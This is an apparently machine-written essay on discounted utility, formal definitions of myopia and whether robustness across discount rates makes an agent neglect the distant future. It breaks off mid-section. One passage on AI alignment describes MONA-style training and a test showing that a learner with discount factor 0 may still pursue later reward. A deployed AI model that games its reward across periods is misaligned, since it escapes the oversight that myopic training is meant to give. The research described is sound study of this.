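# Whether robustness across a range of discount rates makes an agent myopic

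## Discounted utility and the question of robustness

Discounted utility is the standard economic model of choice over time. An agent in the model assigns a number to what it gets in each period, shrinks that number by a fixed proportion for every period of delay, and adds up the results. Paul Samuelson introduced the fixed proportion in 1937 for simplicity, and he denied that the model had any bearing on ethics. Frank Ramsey, who wrote on the subject in 1928, thought that discounting utility was "ethically indefensible". Economists nevertheless came to regard it as the rational way to weigh the future within a few decades, as *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* recounts.

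Decisions about the long term can depend on the discount rate, and economists disagree about what it should be. One remedy is to require preferences to hold across a range of rates. But the range may include rates that leave almost no weight on the distant future, so one might suspect that an agent whose preferences must hold for those rates too will neglect distant outcomes altogether. Economists call such an agent myopic, meaning roughly that no improvement can overturn its strict preferences if it begins late enough. Whether the suspicion is right depends first on what it means for a preference to "hold" across a range.

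### The model

A stream is a sequence of outcomes, one for each period 0, 1, 2 and so on without end. The period utility function u gives the utility of what the agent receives in a single period. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on utility one period later relative to utility now. Two periods of delay mean two multiplications by δ, three periods mean three, and so the discounted utility of a stream x = (x₀, x₁, x₂, …) is

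U(x) = u(x₀) + δu(x₁) + δ²u(x₂) + δ³u(x₃) + …

or, more briefly, the sum of δᵗu(xₜ) over all periods t. The agent prefers x to y if U(x) is greater than U(y). If no period utility is larger in size than some number M, the sum cannot exceed M/(1 − δ), so it is always finite. With δ equal to 1 that guarantee disappears, and two streams that plainly differ in quality can both add up to infinity.

The discount rate r, usually given as a percentage, determines the discount factor through δ = 1/(1 + r), so a higher rate means a lower factor. A rate of 3 percent a year corresponds to δ ≈ 0.971 and a rate of 0.1 percent to δ ≈ 0.999. The difference is small over one year, but it compounds. After 100 years, a unit of utility has a weight of about 0.05 at the first rate and about 0.90 at the second. After 200 years, the weights differ by a factor of roughly 300.

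A preference is complete if, for every pair of streams x and y, the agent finds x at least as good as y, or y at least as good as x, or both, in which case it is indifferent. Ranking by a single discounted sum is always complete, because one of any two numbers is at least as large as the other. An incomplete preference leaves some pairs unranked, which is not the same as indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one offers an extra dollar, but someone who cannot rank them may still be unable to after the dollar is added.

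### Stationarity and the constant factor

Nothing so far explains why the weight should shrink by the same proportion in every period, rather than quickly at first and slowly afterwards. The usual justification goes back to *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (Koopmans 1960), which derives impatience, at least for broad classes of consumption programs, from a few simple postulates about preference. The derivation relies most on stationarity, the condition that if two streams begin with the same outcome, removing that first period and moving everything else one period earlier does not change how the streams are ranked. Adding a shared first period and moving everything else one period later does not change the ranking either.

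Bastianello and Faro (2020), in *Time discounting under uncertainty*, illustrate stationarity with a PhD candidate who is indifferent between two job offers. One university pays 10, 20 and 1 in the first three months, the other pays 5, 23 and 2, and both keep paying after that. A new law then postpones the academic year by a month and requires every university to pay new professors 7 for that month. If the candidate's preferences are stationary, she is still indifferent between the offers.

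If an agent ranks streams by a weighted sum w₀u(x₀) + w₁u(x₁) + w₂u(x₂) + …, stationarity implies that each weight is a constant multiple of the one before. When two streams share their first outcome, the w₀ terms cancel and the weights w₁, w₂, w₃, … decide the comparison. If the shared outcome is removed and the later outcomes each move one period earlier, the weights w₀, w₁, w₂, … decide it instead. Stationarity means that both lists of weights always produce the same ranking, which is possible only if one list is a multiple of the other. (If w₂/w₁ were smaller than w₁/w₀, some sacrifice in one period for a gain in the next would be worth making at the start of the stream but not one period later.) If the multiple is δ, then w₁ = δw₀, w₂ = δw₁ and so on, and with w₀ set to 1 the weight on period t is δᵗ. Anchugina (2015), in *A simple framework for the axiomatization of exponential and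 quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, proves a finite version along these lines and obtains δ < 1 by also assuming that the agent would rather have the better of two outcomes first. If a is better than b, this gives u(a) + δu(b) > u(b) + δu(a), which rearranges to (1 − δ)(u(a) − u(b)) > 0.

The argument assumed a weighted sum, which stationarity alone does not imply. *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008), which repairs several gaps in Koopmans's mathematics, adds the condition that trade-offs between the first two periods do not depend on what comes later, along with completeness, transitivity and some conditions similar to continuity. One of these last conditions, called tail robustness, concerns distant outcomes. If the agent strictly prefers a stream to receiving some outcome β forever, it must still do so after β replaces everything in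 the stream from a sufficiently late date on. So even the ordinary model, with one discount factor and no requirement of robustness across discount rates, limits how much the remote future can matter.

People often violate stationarity. Many would take $100 now over $120 in a week, yet would wait the extra week if both payments were a year further off. This is commonly modeled with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, in which the first period of delay reduces value by a larger proportion than each later one. It is also unclear whether a rational agent must satisfy stationarity. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* gives the example of a diner who prefers a menu of fish, vegetables and fish to one of vegetables, fish and vegetables, but reverses her preference if both menus begin with an additional fish course, because she never wants fish twice in a row. Her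 preferences seem reasonable. Most work on robustness nevertheless assumes a constant discount factor, but does not assume that anyone knows its value.

### One unit now or two units later

Suppose an agent can have 1 unit of utility now or 2 units after 10 periods, with nothing else at stake. The first option has a discounted utility of 1 and the second has 2δ¹⁰. The agent should wait if 2δ¹⁰ > 1, which holds when δ is greater than 2^(−1/10), or about 0.933. This is equivalent to a discount rate below about 7.2 percent per period.

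| δ | Discounted utility of 1 now | Discounted utility of 2 after 10 periods | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.70 | now |
| 0.933 | 1 | 1.00 | (tie) |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1.20 | later |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1.81 | later |

The choice is difficult for an agent that knows only that its discount factor lies between 0.90 and 0.95, or for a committee whose members are split between those two values. An agent that is sure of either value has no such difficulty. The discount set D is the set of factors across which a preference has to hold, usually an interval [a, b]. If D runs from 0.94 to 0.99, every factor in it is above the switching point and favors waiting, whereas an interval from 0.90 to 0.95 includes factors on both sides of that point.

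A longer delay raises the switching point. For 2 units after 100 periods it is about 0.993, so an agent with any discount factor from 0.94 to 0.99 now prefers the immediate unit, although it preferred to wait when the delay was 10 periods.

### Stern, Nordhaus and the choice of a rate

The best-known dispute over a policy that depends on the discount rate concerns the Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change that the British government commissioned from the economist Nicholas Stern. Stern discounted future utility at 0.1 percent a year. He held that the welfare of later generations counts as much as that of the present one, and that the only reason to discount it is the chance that those generations will not exist. On this basis he recommended large and immediate cuts in emissions.

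Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, replied that the recommendation depended on the rate. His climate-economy model, DICE, used a discount rate on utility that starts at 3 percent and declines to about 1 percent over 300 years, chosen to fit market interest rates and observed saving. With that rate, the best carbon price for 2005 was $17.12 per ton of carbon. Nordhaus then changed the rate to 0.1 percent, left everything else unchanged, and got $159. Stern's figure was $311. Lowering the rate raised the price about ninefold within a single model, but left about half of Stern's figure unexplained. Nordhaus said that he could not identify the reasons because the two models differ.

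He also imagined a "wrinkle" in the climate system that will cost 0.01 percent of world output every year from 2200 onward. He calculated that Stern's assumptions would justify paying 15 percent of a year's world consumption today, about $7 trillion, to remove it. Nordhaus thought this absurd. The result follows from the weights: at a discount rate of 0.1 percent, the weights on all years from the 200th onward add up to about 820 times the weight on the present year, whereas at a constant 3 percent they add up to less than a tenth of it. Someone who shares Stern's ethics could answer that a loss to every generation after 2200 should count heavily. Either way, the discount rate determines whether outcomes two centuries away dominate the calculation or barely affect it.

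The 0.1 and 3 percent figures are discount rates on utility. The rate on goods or money is usually higher, because people in a growing economy will be richer and an extra dollar will do less for them. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, puts the overall rate on consumption at 1.4 percent for Stern and 5 percent for Nordhaus's later work, from 2008, with only 1 percentage point of the 5 coming from discounting utility. Even specialists can blur the distinction. Quiggin (2006), in *Reviewing the Stern Review again*, complained that a newspaper column by the economist Hal Varian wrongly implied a near-zero discount rate on cash flows.

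The discount rate on utility also does not determine policy by itself. In a further run, Nordhaus kept the rate at 0.1 percent but made the utility function more sharply curved, so that extra consumption matters less to the rich, and the carbon price fell back to $19.55. Isolating the role of the discount factor therefore requires holding period utility fixed, as Nordhaus did in the comparison where the price rose from $17.12 to $159.

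If utility is held fixed, the disagreement looks just like the choice between 1 unit now and 2 units later, but with a longer delay. At a constant discount rate of 3 percent, 2 later units are worth more than 1 present unit only if they arrive within 23 years. At 0.1 percent, the limit is 693 years. For any delay between 23 and 693 years, the two rates lead to opposite choices, and most of the damage that Stern projected falls in that range.

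Further study of the rate may not bring the two sides together. In *On Multiple Discount Rates*, Chambers and Echenique quote Varian, who called the choice "inherently an ethical judgment". They also cite a survey by Martin Weitzman, who asked more than 2,000 economists what rate they would use for long-term projects such as climate policy. The answers averaged 3.96 percent with a standard deviation of 2.94, and a subsample of 50 especially distinguished economists disagreed just as widely. The US Office of Management and Budget recommends rates from 1 to 7 percent for costs and benefits that span generations. These are rates for evaluating projects, not pure rates on utility, but they show how wide a range a cautious planner might have to allow for.

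Preferences that do not depend on a single discount factor are therefore appealing. A planner who will not choose between Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates could still look for conclusions that hold at both. Chambers and Echenique point out that the planner could at least reject a project if some alternative does better at every rate, since everyone who discounts at a constant rate would agree.

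### Five meanings of robustness

There are at least five things that one could mean by saying that a preference holds for many discount factors.

- The ranking is identical for all of them: every δ in D puts all the streams under consideration in the same order.
- Only unanimous comparisons count: the agent ranks x above y only if x has the higher discounted utility for every δ in D, and otherwise leaves the pair unranked or, where the two always tie, is indifferent.
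- The agent averages the factors: it gives each δ in D a probability weight and ranks streams by their average discounted utility.
- The worst case decides: the agent values each stream at the lowest discounted utility that any δ in D yields, after rescaling so that a constant stream has the same value under every factor.
- One choice stays optimal: a single option from the available menu has the highest discounted utility for every δ in D, whatever happens to the order of the options beneath it.

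Chambers and Echenique develop unanimity, averaging and the worst case as rival accounts of robustness, and they credit averaging to Weitzman. Averaging and the worst case yield complete rankings, while unanimity generally yields an incomplete one. A choice can also stay optimal across a range of discount rates even if those rates rank the alternatives it beats differently. Whether a robust agent must neglect the distant future depends on which account of robustness is used.

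## Formal definitions of myopia, and what a single discount factor implies

"Myopic" could describe an agent that ignores everything after a certain date, or one that gives later outcomes less and less weight. The standard definitions in economics, from Brown and Lewis's *Myopic Economic Agents* (1981), are much less demanding than the word suggests. Under mild conditions, any agent with a single discount factor below 1 satisfies them, even one that discounts as little as Stern. An agent can therefore be myopic in this sense without having preferences that are robust across a range of discount rates.

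### Weak and strong myopia

Outcomes in this literature are amounts, such as quantities of consumption, so a stream is a sequence of real numbers and one can add to it. Each stream is also bounded, meaning that its amounts stay between a fixed floor and ceiling.

Suppose an agent strictly prefers x to y, and someone then adds a constant amount c to y in every period from n onward. The agent's preference is weakly myopic if, for every such x, y and c, there is a date N such that the agent still prefers x whenever the addition starts at N or later. Brown and Lewis (1978), in the working-paper version of their article, describe the addition as a "stationary consumption plan which begins sufficiently far in the future". Strong myopia is the same condition with any bounded stream z in place of the constant c. The agent must still prefer x after y gains the part of z from period n onward, if n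 is large enough. Raut (1986), in *Myopic Topologies on General Commodity Spaces*, gives both definitions in this form and extends them to outcomes that depend on chance as well as on time.

If a weakly myopic agent prefers 1 unit now to nothing, it also prefers 1 unit now to a permanent income of 1 unit per period that starts late enough. The same is true of a permanent income of 1,000 units per period, although it may have to start later. The start date N can depend on x, y and c, and the definition sets no limit on how late it can be.

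An agent that values a stream by its limit superior, roughly the highest level to which the stream keeps returning, fails even this test. A permanent gain of 1 unit raises that level by 1 however late it starts, while changes to the first million periods make no difference. Orrillo and Rosas Bazán (2014), in *Hyperopic Strict Topologies on l∞*, call such preferences hyperopic, or far-sighted. An agent that cares only about the long-run average of a stream fails the test for the same reason.

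Raut observes that weak and strong myopia coincide if preferences are monotone, meaning that having at least as much in every period is never worse. Any bounded stream z lies below some constant c, so adding the late part of z to y cannot improve y more than adding c from the same date. So if x is still preferred to y after c is added, it is also preferred when the late part of z is added instead.

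Without monotonicity the two can come apart. Imagine an agent that adds up discounted consumption but also likes perpetual variety, so that it values x at

x₀ + δx₁ + δ²x₂ + … + lim sup |xₜ₊₁ − xₜ|.

The last term measures swings between neighboring periods that never die out. A constant gain from a late date onward changes only one of those swings, so the last term stays the same and the discounted sum rises very little. The agent is therefore weakly myopic. It is not strongly myopic, because it values 1 unit now at 1 but values a stream that alternates between 2 and 0 from some late date onward at more than 2, no matter how late the alternation starts. Most of the preferences in the rest of the subject are monotone, so the distinction seldom matters.

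### Which streams count as close

Brown and Lewis arrived at these definitions through continuity. A preference is continuous if sufficiently small changes to two streams cannot overturn a strict preference between them. The usual ways of measuring a small change all agree when there are finitely many periods, but not when there are infinitely many. In the infinite case, one has to choose a topology, which formally specifies which streams count as close to each other.

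Andrade, Bastianello and Orrillo (2026), in *Future-blindness and the product topology*, illustrate the choice by asking whether a stream that contains one unit in period i and nothing in any other period gets closer to a stream of nothing as i grows.

Consider a sequence of streams in which the i-th stream has one unit in period i and 0 in every other period. Under the sup-norm topology, the distance between two streams is the largest gap between them in any one period. The sequence therefore does not approach the zero stream, because its distance from that stream is always 1, however late the unit arrives. Under the product topology, a sequence of streams approaches a limit if the amount in each given period does. The sequence then approaches the zero stream, because the amount in any given period is 0 once the unit has moved past it. This holds even if the unit in period i is replaced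 by a prize of 10ⁱ.

The Mackey topology lies between these two. On bounded streams, it can be described using lists of weights that shrink to zero, however slowly. For each list, the weighted gap between two streams is the largest product of a period's gap and its weight. A sequence of streams approaches a limit if this weighted gap goes to zero for every such list. A single unit in period i therefore approaches the zero stream as i grows, and so does any fixed bounded stream as one sets more and more of its early periods to zero. A prize of 10ⁱ in period i does not, because some lists of weights shrink more slowly than the prize grows.

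Suppose that an agent with Mackey-continuous preferences strictly prefers x to y. Adding the late part of z to y produces a stream as close to y as we like if the addition starts late enough, so the agent still prefers x, as strong myopia requires. Brown and Lewis also proved that the Mackey topology is the finest that guarantees strong myopia among topologies that separate any two streams and satisfy a technical condition called local convexity. A finer topology makes continuity easier to satisfy because fewer streams count as close, and under any finer one of this kind some continuous preference is not strongly myopic.

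Continuity can therefore be a substantive assumption about the future. Andrade and colleagues quote Lars-Gunnar Svensson, who wrote in 1980 that a continuity assumption "also reflects a value judgement". The strength of the assumption depends on the topology. Sup-norm continuity is a weak assumption, since both discounted utility and the limit superior satisfy it.

However, strong myopia does not require continuity. A lexicographic ranking compares two streams only by the first period in which they differ. It is strongly myopic because nothing after that period can matter, but it is discontinuous even in the sup norm. For every k, the stream (1/k, −1, −1, −1, …) ranks above a stream of zeros because its first entry is larger, but as k grows it approaches (0, −1, −1, −1, …), which ranks below the stream of zeros.

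Economists originally wanted Mackey continuity for the theory of markets. Truman Bewley used it in 1972 to prove that an economy with infinitely many goods has an equilibrium, and Aloisio Araujo showed in 1985 that equilibrium can fail without it. Raut's argument for a generalized version of Araujo's result involves two consumers. One cares only about the infinitely remote future, so no finite stretch of time matters to her, while the other gives some weight to every period. An efficient division of goods gives the second consumer everything before year 100, since it is worth nothing to the first. The same is true of everything before year 1,000, or before any other date. Every year comes before some date, so an efficient division leaves the first consumer with nothing. She would be better off keeping what she started with, so no efficient division is acceptable to her.

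The same concern explains why theorists avoid a discount factor of exactly 1. *Equilibrium Stability and Uniqueness with a Large Number of Commodities* (2026) analyzes economies with long but finite lists of goods, and its analysis would still apply with δ = 1. But as the lists got longer, these economies would no longer approximate one with infinitely many goods in which remote goods become irrelevant.

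### How late is late enough

For an agent with one discount factor below 1, a direct calculation establishes myopia without any topology. Let u be continuous and let the streams be bounded. Suppose that the agent strictly prefers x to y, and write ε for the gap between their discounted utilities, so that

U(x) − U(y) = ε > 0.

Now improve y by a constant c from period n onward. The amounts in y, before and after the improvement, all lie within some finite interval. A continuous function is bounded on a closed interval of this kind, so there is a number M such that the improvement changes the utility of any single period by at most M. The total change in discounted utility is then at most

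Mδⁿ + Mδⁿ⁺¹ + Mδⁿ⁺² + … = Mδⁿ/(1 − δ).

Because δ is less than 1, δⁿ shrinks toward zero as n grows, and this bound eventually falls below ε. From then on, the improvement is too small to close the gap, so the agent is weakly myopic. The argument does not depend on c being constant, so it also proves strong myopia.

The calculation also gives a date. The improvement can no longer overturn the preference once δⁿ < ε(1 − δ)/M, or equivalently once n > log(ε(1 − δ)/M) / log(δ). The results for ε = M = 1 are as follows.

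| δ | Discount rate per period | First period from which the tail cannot matter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11.1% | 22 |
| 0.99 | 1.01% | 459 |
| 0.999 | 0.10% | 6,905 |

These dates are exact for some choices. Let u(x) = x, and let the agent choose between 1 unit now and a permanent income of 1 unit per period that starts in period n. At δ = 0.99 it takes the income if n is 458 or less and the immediate unit otherwise. Raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the date by about 21, although the weight on the next period rises by only a tenth, because each period of delay removes less value and the delayed income is worth more to begin with.

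If each period is a year, Nordhaus's initial rate of 3 percent, held constant, puts the date 120 years away, and Stern's 0.1 percent puts it 6,913 years away. Both agents are strongly myopic, even though Nordhaus objected that Stern's rate gives the years after 2200 far too much weight. An agent with a discount factor of 0.999999 is also strongly myopic, with a date about 13.8 million periods away. Any agent with δ below 1 is myopic in this sense, however patient it is.

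The agent also has no single horizon beyond which it neglects outcomes in every choice. It neglects sufficiently late improvements in each comparison, but the cutoff date in the table depends on ε, the gap in value between the two streams, and ε can be arbitrarily small. At δ = 0.99, reducing the gap from 1 to 0.001 moves the date from period 459 to period 1,146, and a gap of one millionth moves it to period 1,833. For any proposed horizon, one can find two streams so nearly equal in value that a 1-unit income starting after the horizon reverses the agent's preference.

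The bound Mδⁿ/(1 − δ) increases with δ, so if an interval of discount factors has an upper end below 1, the bound at that end holds for every factor in the interval.

### Bounded and unbounded utility

So far M has depended on the streams and on the size of the improvement. If u is bounded, the difference between its supremum and infimum can serve as M for all streams and improvements. The date then depends only on ε and δ, so all comparisons with the same gap have the same horizon, and no improvement that begins after it can matter, however large.

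Suppose that amounts are never negative and that u(x) = x/(1 + x), which rises from 0 toward 1 but never reaches it. Having 1 unit now instead of nothing is worth 0.5 to an agent with δ = 0.9. No income starting in period 29 or later can make up for losing that unit, because even arbitrarily large amounts in every period from then on would add less than 0.48. With linear utility, u(x) = x, a permanent income of 3 units per period from period 29 would be enough.

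Linear utility is unbounded, and an agent with unbounded utility will wait any number of periods for a large enough payment. At δ = 0.9 with u(x) = x, the agent prefers a single payment in period 100 to 1 unit now if the payment exceeds about 37,600 units. For a payment in period 1,000, the threshold is roughly 6 × 10⁴⁵ units at δ = 0.9, but only about 2.7 units at δ = 0.999.

The agent with linear utility is still strongly myopic, because the definition fixes the prize first and then delays it, and a long enough delay makes any fixed prize too small to matter. The definition still allows a large enough prize to matter at any given delay. Whether the agent neglects the distant future in practice therefore depends on how large the stakes there could be. If the possible stakes grow with time as fast as the discount weights shrink, their discounted value never becomes negligible.

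The restriction to bounded streams matters here as well. Suppose a gain grows by the factor 1/δ each period, so that each period's gain is worth 1 unit of present utility. The gains after any date then sum to infinity, so no delay makes them negligible. Drugeon and Ha-Huy (2018), in *A Not so Myopic Axiomatization of Discounting*, defend the restriction with an argument they trace to Bewley, that the earth's resources are limited. This is reasonable for consumption on one planet, though it assumes that consumption will never exceed some fixed level.

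### Agents that are blind to the future

Andrade and colleagues propose two stricter conditions for agents that actually stop paying attention to later periods. An agent is N-blind if nothing after a fixed period N affects its preferences, or equivalently, if it is indifferent between any two streams that agree up to and including period N. Such an agent might be saving the effort of thinking further ahead, or might not care about later generations.

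Eventual blindness allows the cut-off to vary from one comparison to another, but allows the agent no compensation for delay. Take any schedule of improvements, one for each starting date, that may become larger the later they start. If the agent strictly prefers x to y, then beyond some date none of the scheduled improvements to y can change this. It follows that the date depends only on x and y. (If there were infinitely many dates at which some improvement or other could reverse the preference, one could put those improvements into a single schedule, and the schedule would violate the condition.)

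An agent with discounted utility may or may not be eventually blind, depending on u. At δ = 1/2 with u(x) = x, a permanent gain of 2ᵏ that starts in period k adds exactly 2 to discounted utility, whatever k is. The agent will therefore give up 1 unit now for such a gain, however late it starts, so it is not eventually blind. If u is bounded, the agent is eventually blind, because the size of the improvement no longer matters once the tail bound falls below ε. Andrade and colleagues use a similar pair of examples to show that discounted utility is also continuous in the product topology when u is bounded, but not when u is linear. Their main theorem is that the product topology is the finest locally convex topology that guarantees eventual blindness, just as the Mackey topology is for strong myopia.

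| Condition | Late changes that cannot overturn a preference for x over y | What the cut-off depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak myopia | a given constant gain | x, y and the gain | the agent that likes perpetual variety |
| Strong myopia | a given bounded change | x, y and the change | δ < 1 with linear u |
| Eventual blindness | changes of any size | x and y | δ < 1 with bounded u; lexicographic ranking |
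| N-blindness | changes of any size | nothing | adding up u over periods 0 to N |

For monotone preferences the first two conditions are equivalent, and each condition in the table implies those above it. The fourth condition is much stronger than the second. An agent can satisfy strong myopia and still sacrifice a great deal for outcomes thousands of periods away, whereas an N-blind agent will sacrifice nothing for an outcome in period N + 1.

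Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems act as their designers intend, usually use "myopic" to mean an extreme case of N-blindness. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose actions that earn numerical rewards, and designers commonly discount later rewards by a constant factor. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train a system to maximize only the reward for its next action, which they note is equivalent to a discount factor of 0. This puts all the weight on period 0, so the agent is N-blind with N = 0. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) uses "myopic" in the same way and describes a test in which one action always raises the present reward but lowers the next one. A learner that values only present reward should take that action every time, but the experiments show that setting the factor to 0 does not by itself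 guarantee this behavior.

An agent with δ = 0.999 would be strongly myopic according to Brown and Lewis but not at all myopic in the alignment sense. Even an agent with δ = 0 can take later periods into account if its present reward reflects them. In the method Farquhar and colleagues propose, an overseer estimates how useful an action will be later and includes this estimate in the immediate reward. The agent gives no weight to future rewards, but it can still learn to take actions that the overseer expects to be useful later.

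### Measuring the weight of the distant future

Drugeon and Ha-Huy examine two candidates for a single number that could replace these definitions and measure how much the distant future counts. They scale the agent's valuation so that receiving an amount b in every period has the value b. For discounted utility with u(x) = x, this means multiplying the sum by 1 − δ. Both numbers start from a stream of zeros. The first is the limit of the rise in value from adding 1 unit in every period after some date, as that date moves further into the future. The second is the limit of the fall in value from subtracting 1 unit instead. Under discounted utility both numbers are 0, and for an agent that cares only about the limit superior both are 1.

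An agent need not be myopic even if both numbers are 0, as Drugeon and Ha-Huy show. Their counterexample is a planner who looks after the worse off of two people. In a simple version, one person cares only about the amount in period 0, and the other cares about the amount in period 1 or the stream's long-run floor (its limit inferior, the counterpart of the limit superior), whichever is higher. A remote gain or loss added to a stream of zeros has no value for the planner, because the first person gets 0 either way and the second never gets less than 0. The result is different for the stream (3, 1, 0, 0, 0, …). The first person values it at 3 and the second at 1, so the planner values it at 1. If 2 units are added in every period after some remote date, the second person's value rises to 2, and so does the planner's. The planner therefore prefers a constant 1.5 to the original stream but prefers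 the improved stream to a constant 1.5, however late the improvement begins.

The planner is therefore not even weakly myopic. Starting from zeros hides this, because the first person then has nothing and the planner attends to no one else. The definitions of weak and strong myopia avoid the problem by covering every pair of streams.

Drugeon and Ha-Huy restore the connection with two additional axioms. The first requires that comparisons between remote parts of streams do not depend on what comes earlier. The second requires that comparisons between early parts do not depend on the remote future, and the planner violates it. Given both axioms and some standard conditions, the agent's valuation of a stream is a weighted average of a near-future value and a distant-future value. The weight on the distant-future value is the number for remote gains if the distant future is better than the near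 future, and the number for remote losses if it is worse. Under these conditions the agent is myopic exactly when both numbers are 0.

The two weights can differ, for example 0.1 for remote gains and 0.3 for remote losses. A stream with a near-future value of 10 and a distant-future value of 20 is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11. If the values are swapped, the stream is worth 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 = 17. This agent gives the distant future three times as much weight when it is worse than the near future as when it is better. Discounted utility with a single factor below 1 cannot produce this asymmetry, but a worst-case rule over factors that come arbitrarily close to 1 can.

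## When one complete ranking is the same for many discount factors

The strictest kind of robustness requires every discount factor in D to put the streams in the same order. An agent that met this requirement would not need to know which factor was right. The streams it has to compare determine whether it can meet the requirement and whether doing so means neglecting the distant future. If it compares all streams and period utility can take any value in some range, no two factors give the same ranking. If it compares all streams but each period is either good or bad, some factors give the same ranking, but they are all so low that the first period in which two streams differ determines their order. If it compares only a few streams, the shared ranking can be patient.

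In all these cases the period utility function u stays the same while δ varies. Choices between single payments at different dates are a special case, because there a change in u can cancel out a change in δ.

### Why two factors usually disagree

Let δ and δ′ be two discount factors, with δ′ the higher. Suppose that u(0) = 0 and that u takes every value from 0 up to some positive number. Choose an amount y with positive utility. Some amount x then has a utility strictly between δu(y) and δ′u(y). Suppose the agent must choose between x now and y one period later, with nothing in any other period. It takes x if its discount factor is δ, because u(x) > δu(y), but waits for y if the factor is δ′, because u(x) < δ′u(y).

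In *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience*, Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko (2016) repeat an example from the economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv about a two-person household. Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5, and Patience has a discount factor of 0.8. They must choose between 10 units of utility today and 15 tomorrow. Constantine values the later option at 7.5 and Patience values it at 12, so he wants to take the 10 units and she wants to wait. They disagree whenever the earlier option is worth between 50 and 80 percent of the later one.

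Two similar discount factors lead to different choices in few cases when the delay between options is short, but in many when it is long. With a delay of one year, Stern's and Nordhaus's rates lead to different choices only if the earlier option is worth between about 97.1 and 99.9 percent of the later one. With a delay of 100 years, the range is about 5 to 90 percent.

Two different discount factors cannot give the same ranking of all streams, even if each is paired with a different utility function. If u with the factor δ and v with the factor δ′ rank all streams identically, then δ = δ′, and v = Au + B for some constants A > 0 and B, so the utility functions can differ only in their unit and zero point. Anchugina proves this uniqueness theorem for finite streams in which the outcome in each period is a lottery, and Benoît and Ok (2005), in *Delay Aversion*, state the same conclusion for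 infinite streams of consumption.

Like the derivation of the constant factor from stationarity, the proof uses the fact that two lists of weights are multiples of each other if they always produce the same ranking. Here the weights are 1, δ, δ², … and 1, δ′, δ′², …. Both lists begin with 1, so the multiple must be 1. The second entries are therefore equal, so δ = δ′.

Two different discount factors therefore never rank all streams the same way if u takes every value in an interval. No agent can then be robust in this sense, so whether robustness would make it myopic does not arise as a question.

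### Good periods and bad periods

The argument above works only if some amount has a utility between two values that might be very close together. If utility can take only a few values, there may be no such amount. In the simplest case, every period is either good, with utility 1, or bad, with utility 0.

Suppose that δ is less than 1/2. An endless run of good periods starting next period is worth

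δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ),

which is less than 1. One good period now is therefore worth more than all the later periods put together. The same holds from any later date. Suppose that x and y first differ in period k, where x is good and y is bad. The worst case for x is that it is bad in every later period while y is good in all of them. Even then,

U(x) − U(y) = δᵏ − (δᵏ⁺¹ + δᵏ⁺² + …) = δᵏ(1 − δ/(1 − δ)) > 0.

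The first difference decides every comparison, so the ranking is lexicographic. The proof assumes only that δ is between 0 and 1/2, so all discount factors in that range produce the same complete ranking. Like any lexicographic ranking, it is eventually blind, because nothing after the first difference affects the comparison.

A factor below 1/2 means a discount rate above 100 percent per period. This would be absurd for a period of a year, but not for a generation. With periods of 25 years, every annual rate above about 2.8 percent gives a factor below 1/2. An agent using Nordhaus's initial rate of 3 percent, held constant, would therefore prefer one good generation followed by endless bad ones to one bad generation followed by endless good ones. An agent using Stern's 0.1 percent, which gives a factor of about 0.975 per generation, would have the opposite preference.

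No two discount factors from 1/2 upward give the same complete ranking. At δ = 1/2, one good period now ties with an endless run of good periods starting next period, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. At any higher factor the endless run is worth more than 1, but making some of its periods bad can bring its value down to exactly 1. We can choose these by going through periods 1, 2, 3 and so on in order, making each one good unless this would push the running total above 1.

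At δ = 0.6, for example, periods 1 and 2 contribute 0.6 and 0.36, for a total of 0.96. Adding any of periods 3 to 6 would push the total above 1, so they are bad. Period 7 adds about 0.028. Period 8 would push the total above 1, so it is also bad. Period 9 adds about 0.010, bringing the total to 0.998.

This greedy procedure always brings the total to 1 in the limit. The reason is that the remaining shortfall never exceeds the combined value of the periods still to come:

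- At the start the shortfall is 1, and the periods to come are worth δ/(1 − δ), which is at least 1 because δ is at least 1/2.
- If the procedure makes a period good, the shortfall and the value of the periods to come both fall by the same amount.
- If it makes period t bad, the shortfall must be less than δᵗ, while the periods after t are worth δᵗ × δ/(1 − δ), which is at least δᵗ.

The value of the periods still to come shrinks to zero as the procedure continues, so the shortfall does too.

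An agent with the factor δ is therefore indifferent between one good period now and the stream that the procedure constructs. The stream's good periods all come later, so each is worth more at a higher factor and less at a lower one. An agent with any higher factor strictly prefers the stream, and an agent with any lower factor strictly prefers the good period now. For example, when δ ≈ 0.618, the stream has only two good periods, periods 1 and 2, because δ + δ² = 1. Two agents with factors of 0.6 and 0.65 will therefore disagree about whether those two good periods are better than one now.

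If each period in a stream is either good or bad, two or more different discount factors give the same complete ranking of streams only if all of them are below 1/2, and that ranking is lexicographic.

Part of this carries over to any finite set of utility levels. Let g be the smallest difference between two distinct levels, and G the difference between the highest level and the lowest. If two streams first differ in period k, that period contributes at least gδᵏ to the difference in their values, and all later periods together can offset at most Gδᵏ⁺¹/(1 − δ). The first difference is therefore decisive if g > Gδ/(1 − δ), which rearranges to

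δ < g/(g + G).

All factors below this bound share one lexicographic ranking. A factor is below the bound when its discount rate r exceeds G/g, which is 100 percent per period for two levels and 1,000 percent for eleven equally spaced ones. The bound on δ falls toward zero as the levels become more finely spaced, which fits the result that no agreement is possible when u takes every value in an interval. The condition is sufficient for agreement, but the greedy argument applies only to two levels, so it does not show whether factors above the bound can agree when there are more.

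### Short lists of options

Patient factors can agree if the agent has to rank only finitely many streams and each of them ends after finitely many periods. If the last period is T, the difference in value between two such streams is

U(x) − U(y) = (u(x₀) − u(y₀)) + (u(x₁) − u(y₁))δ + … + (u(x_T) − u(y_T))δᵀ.

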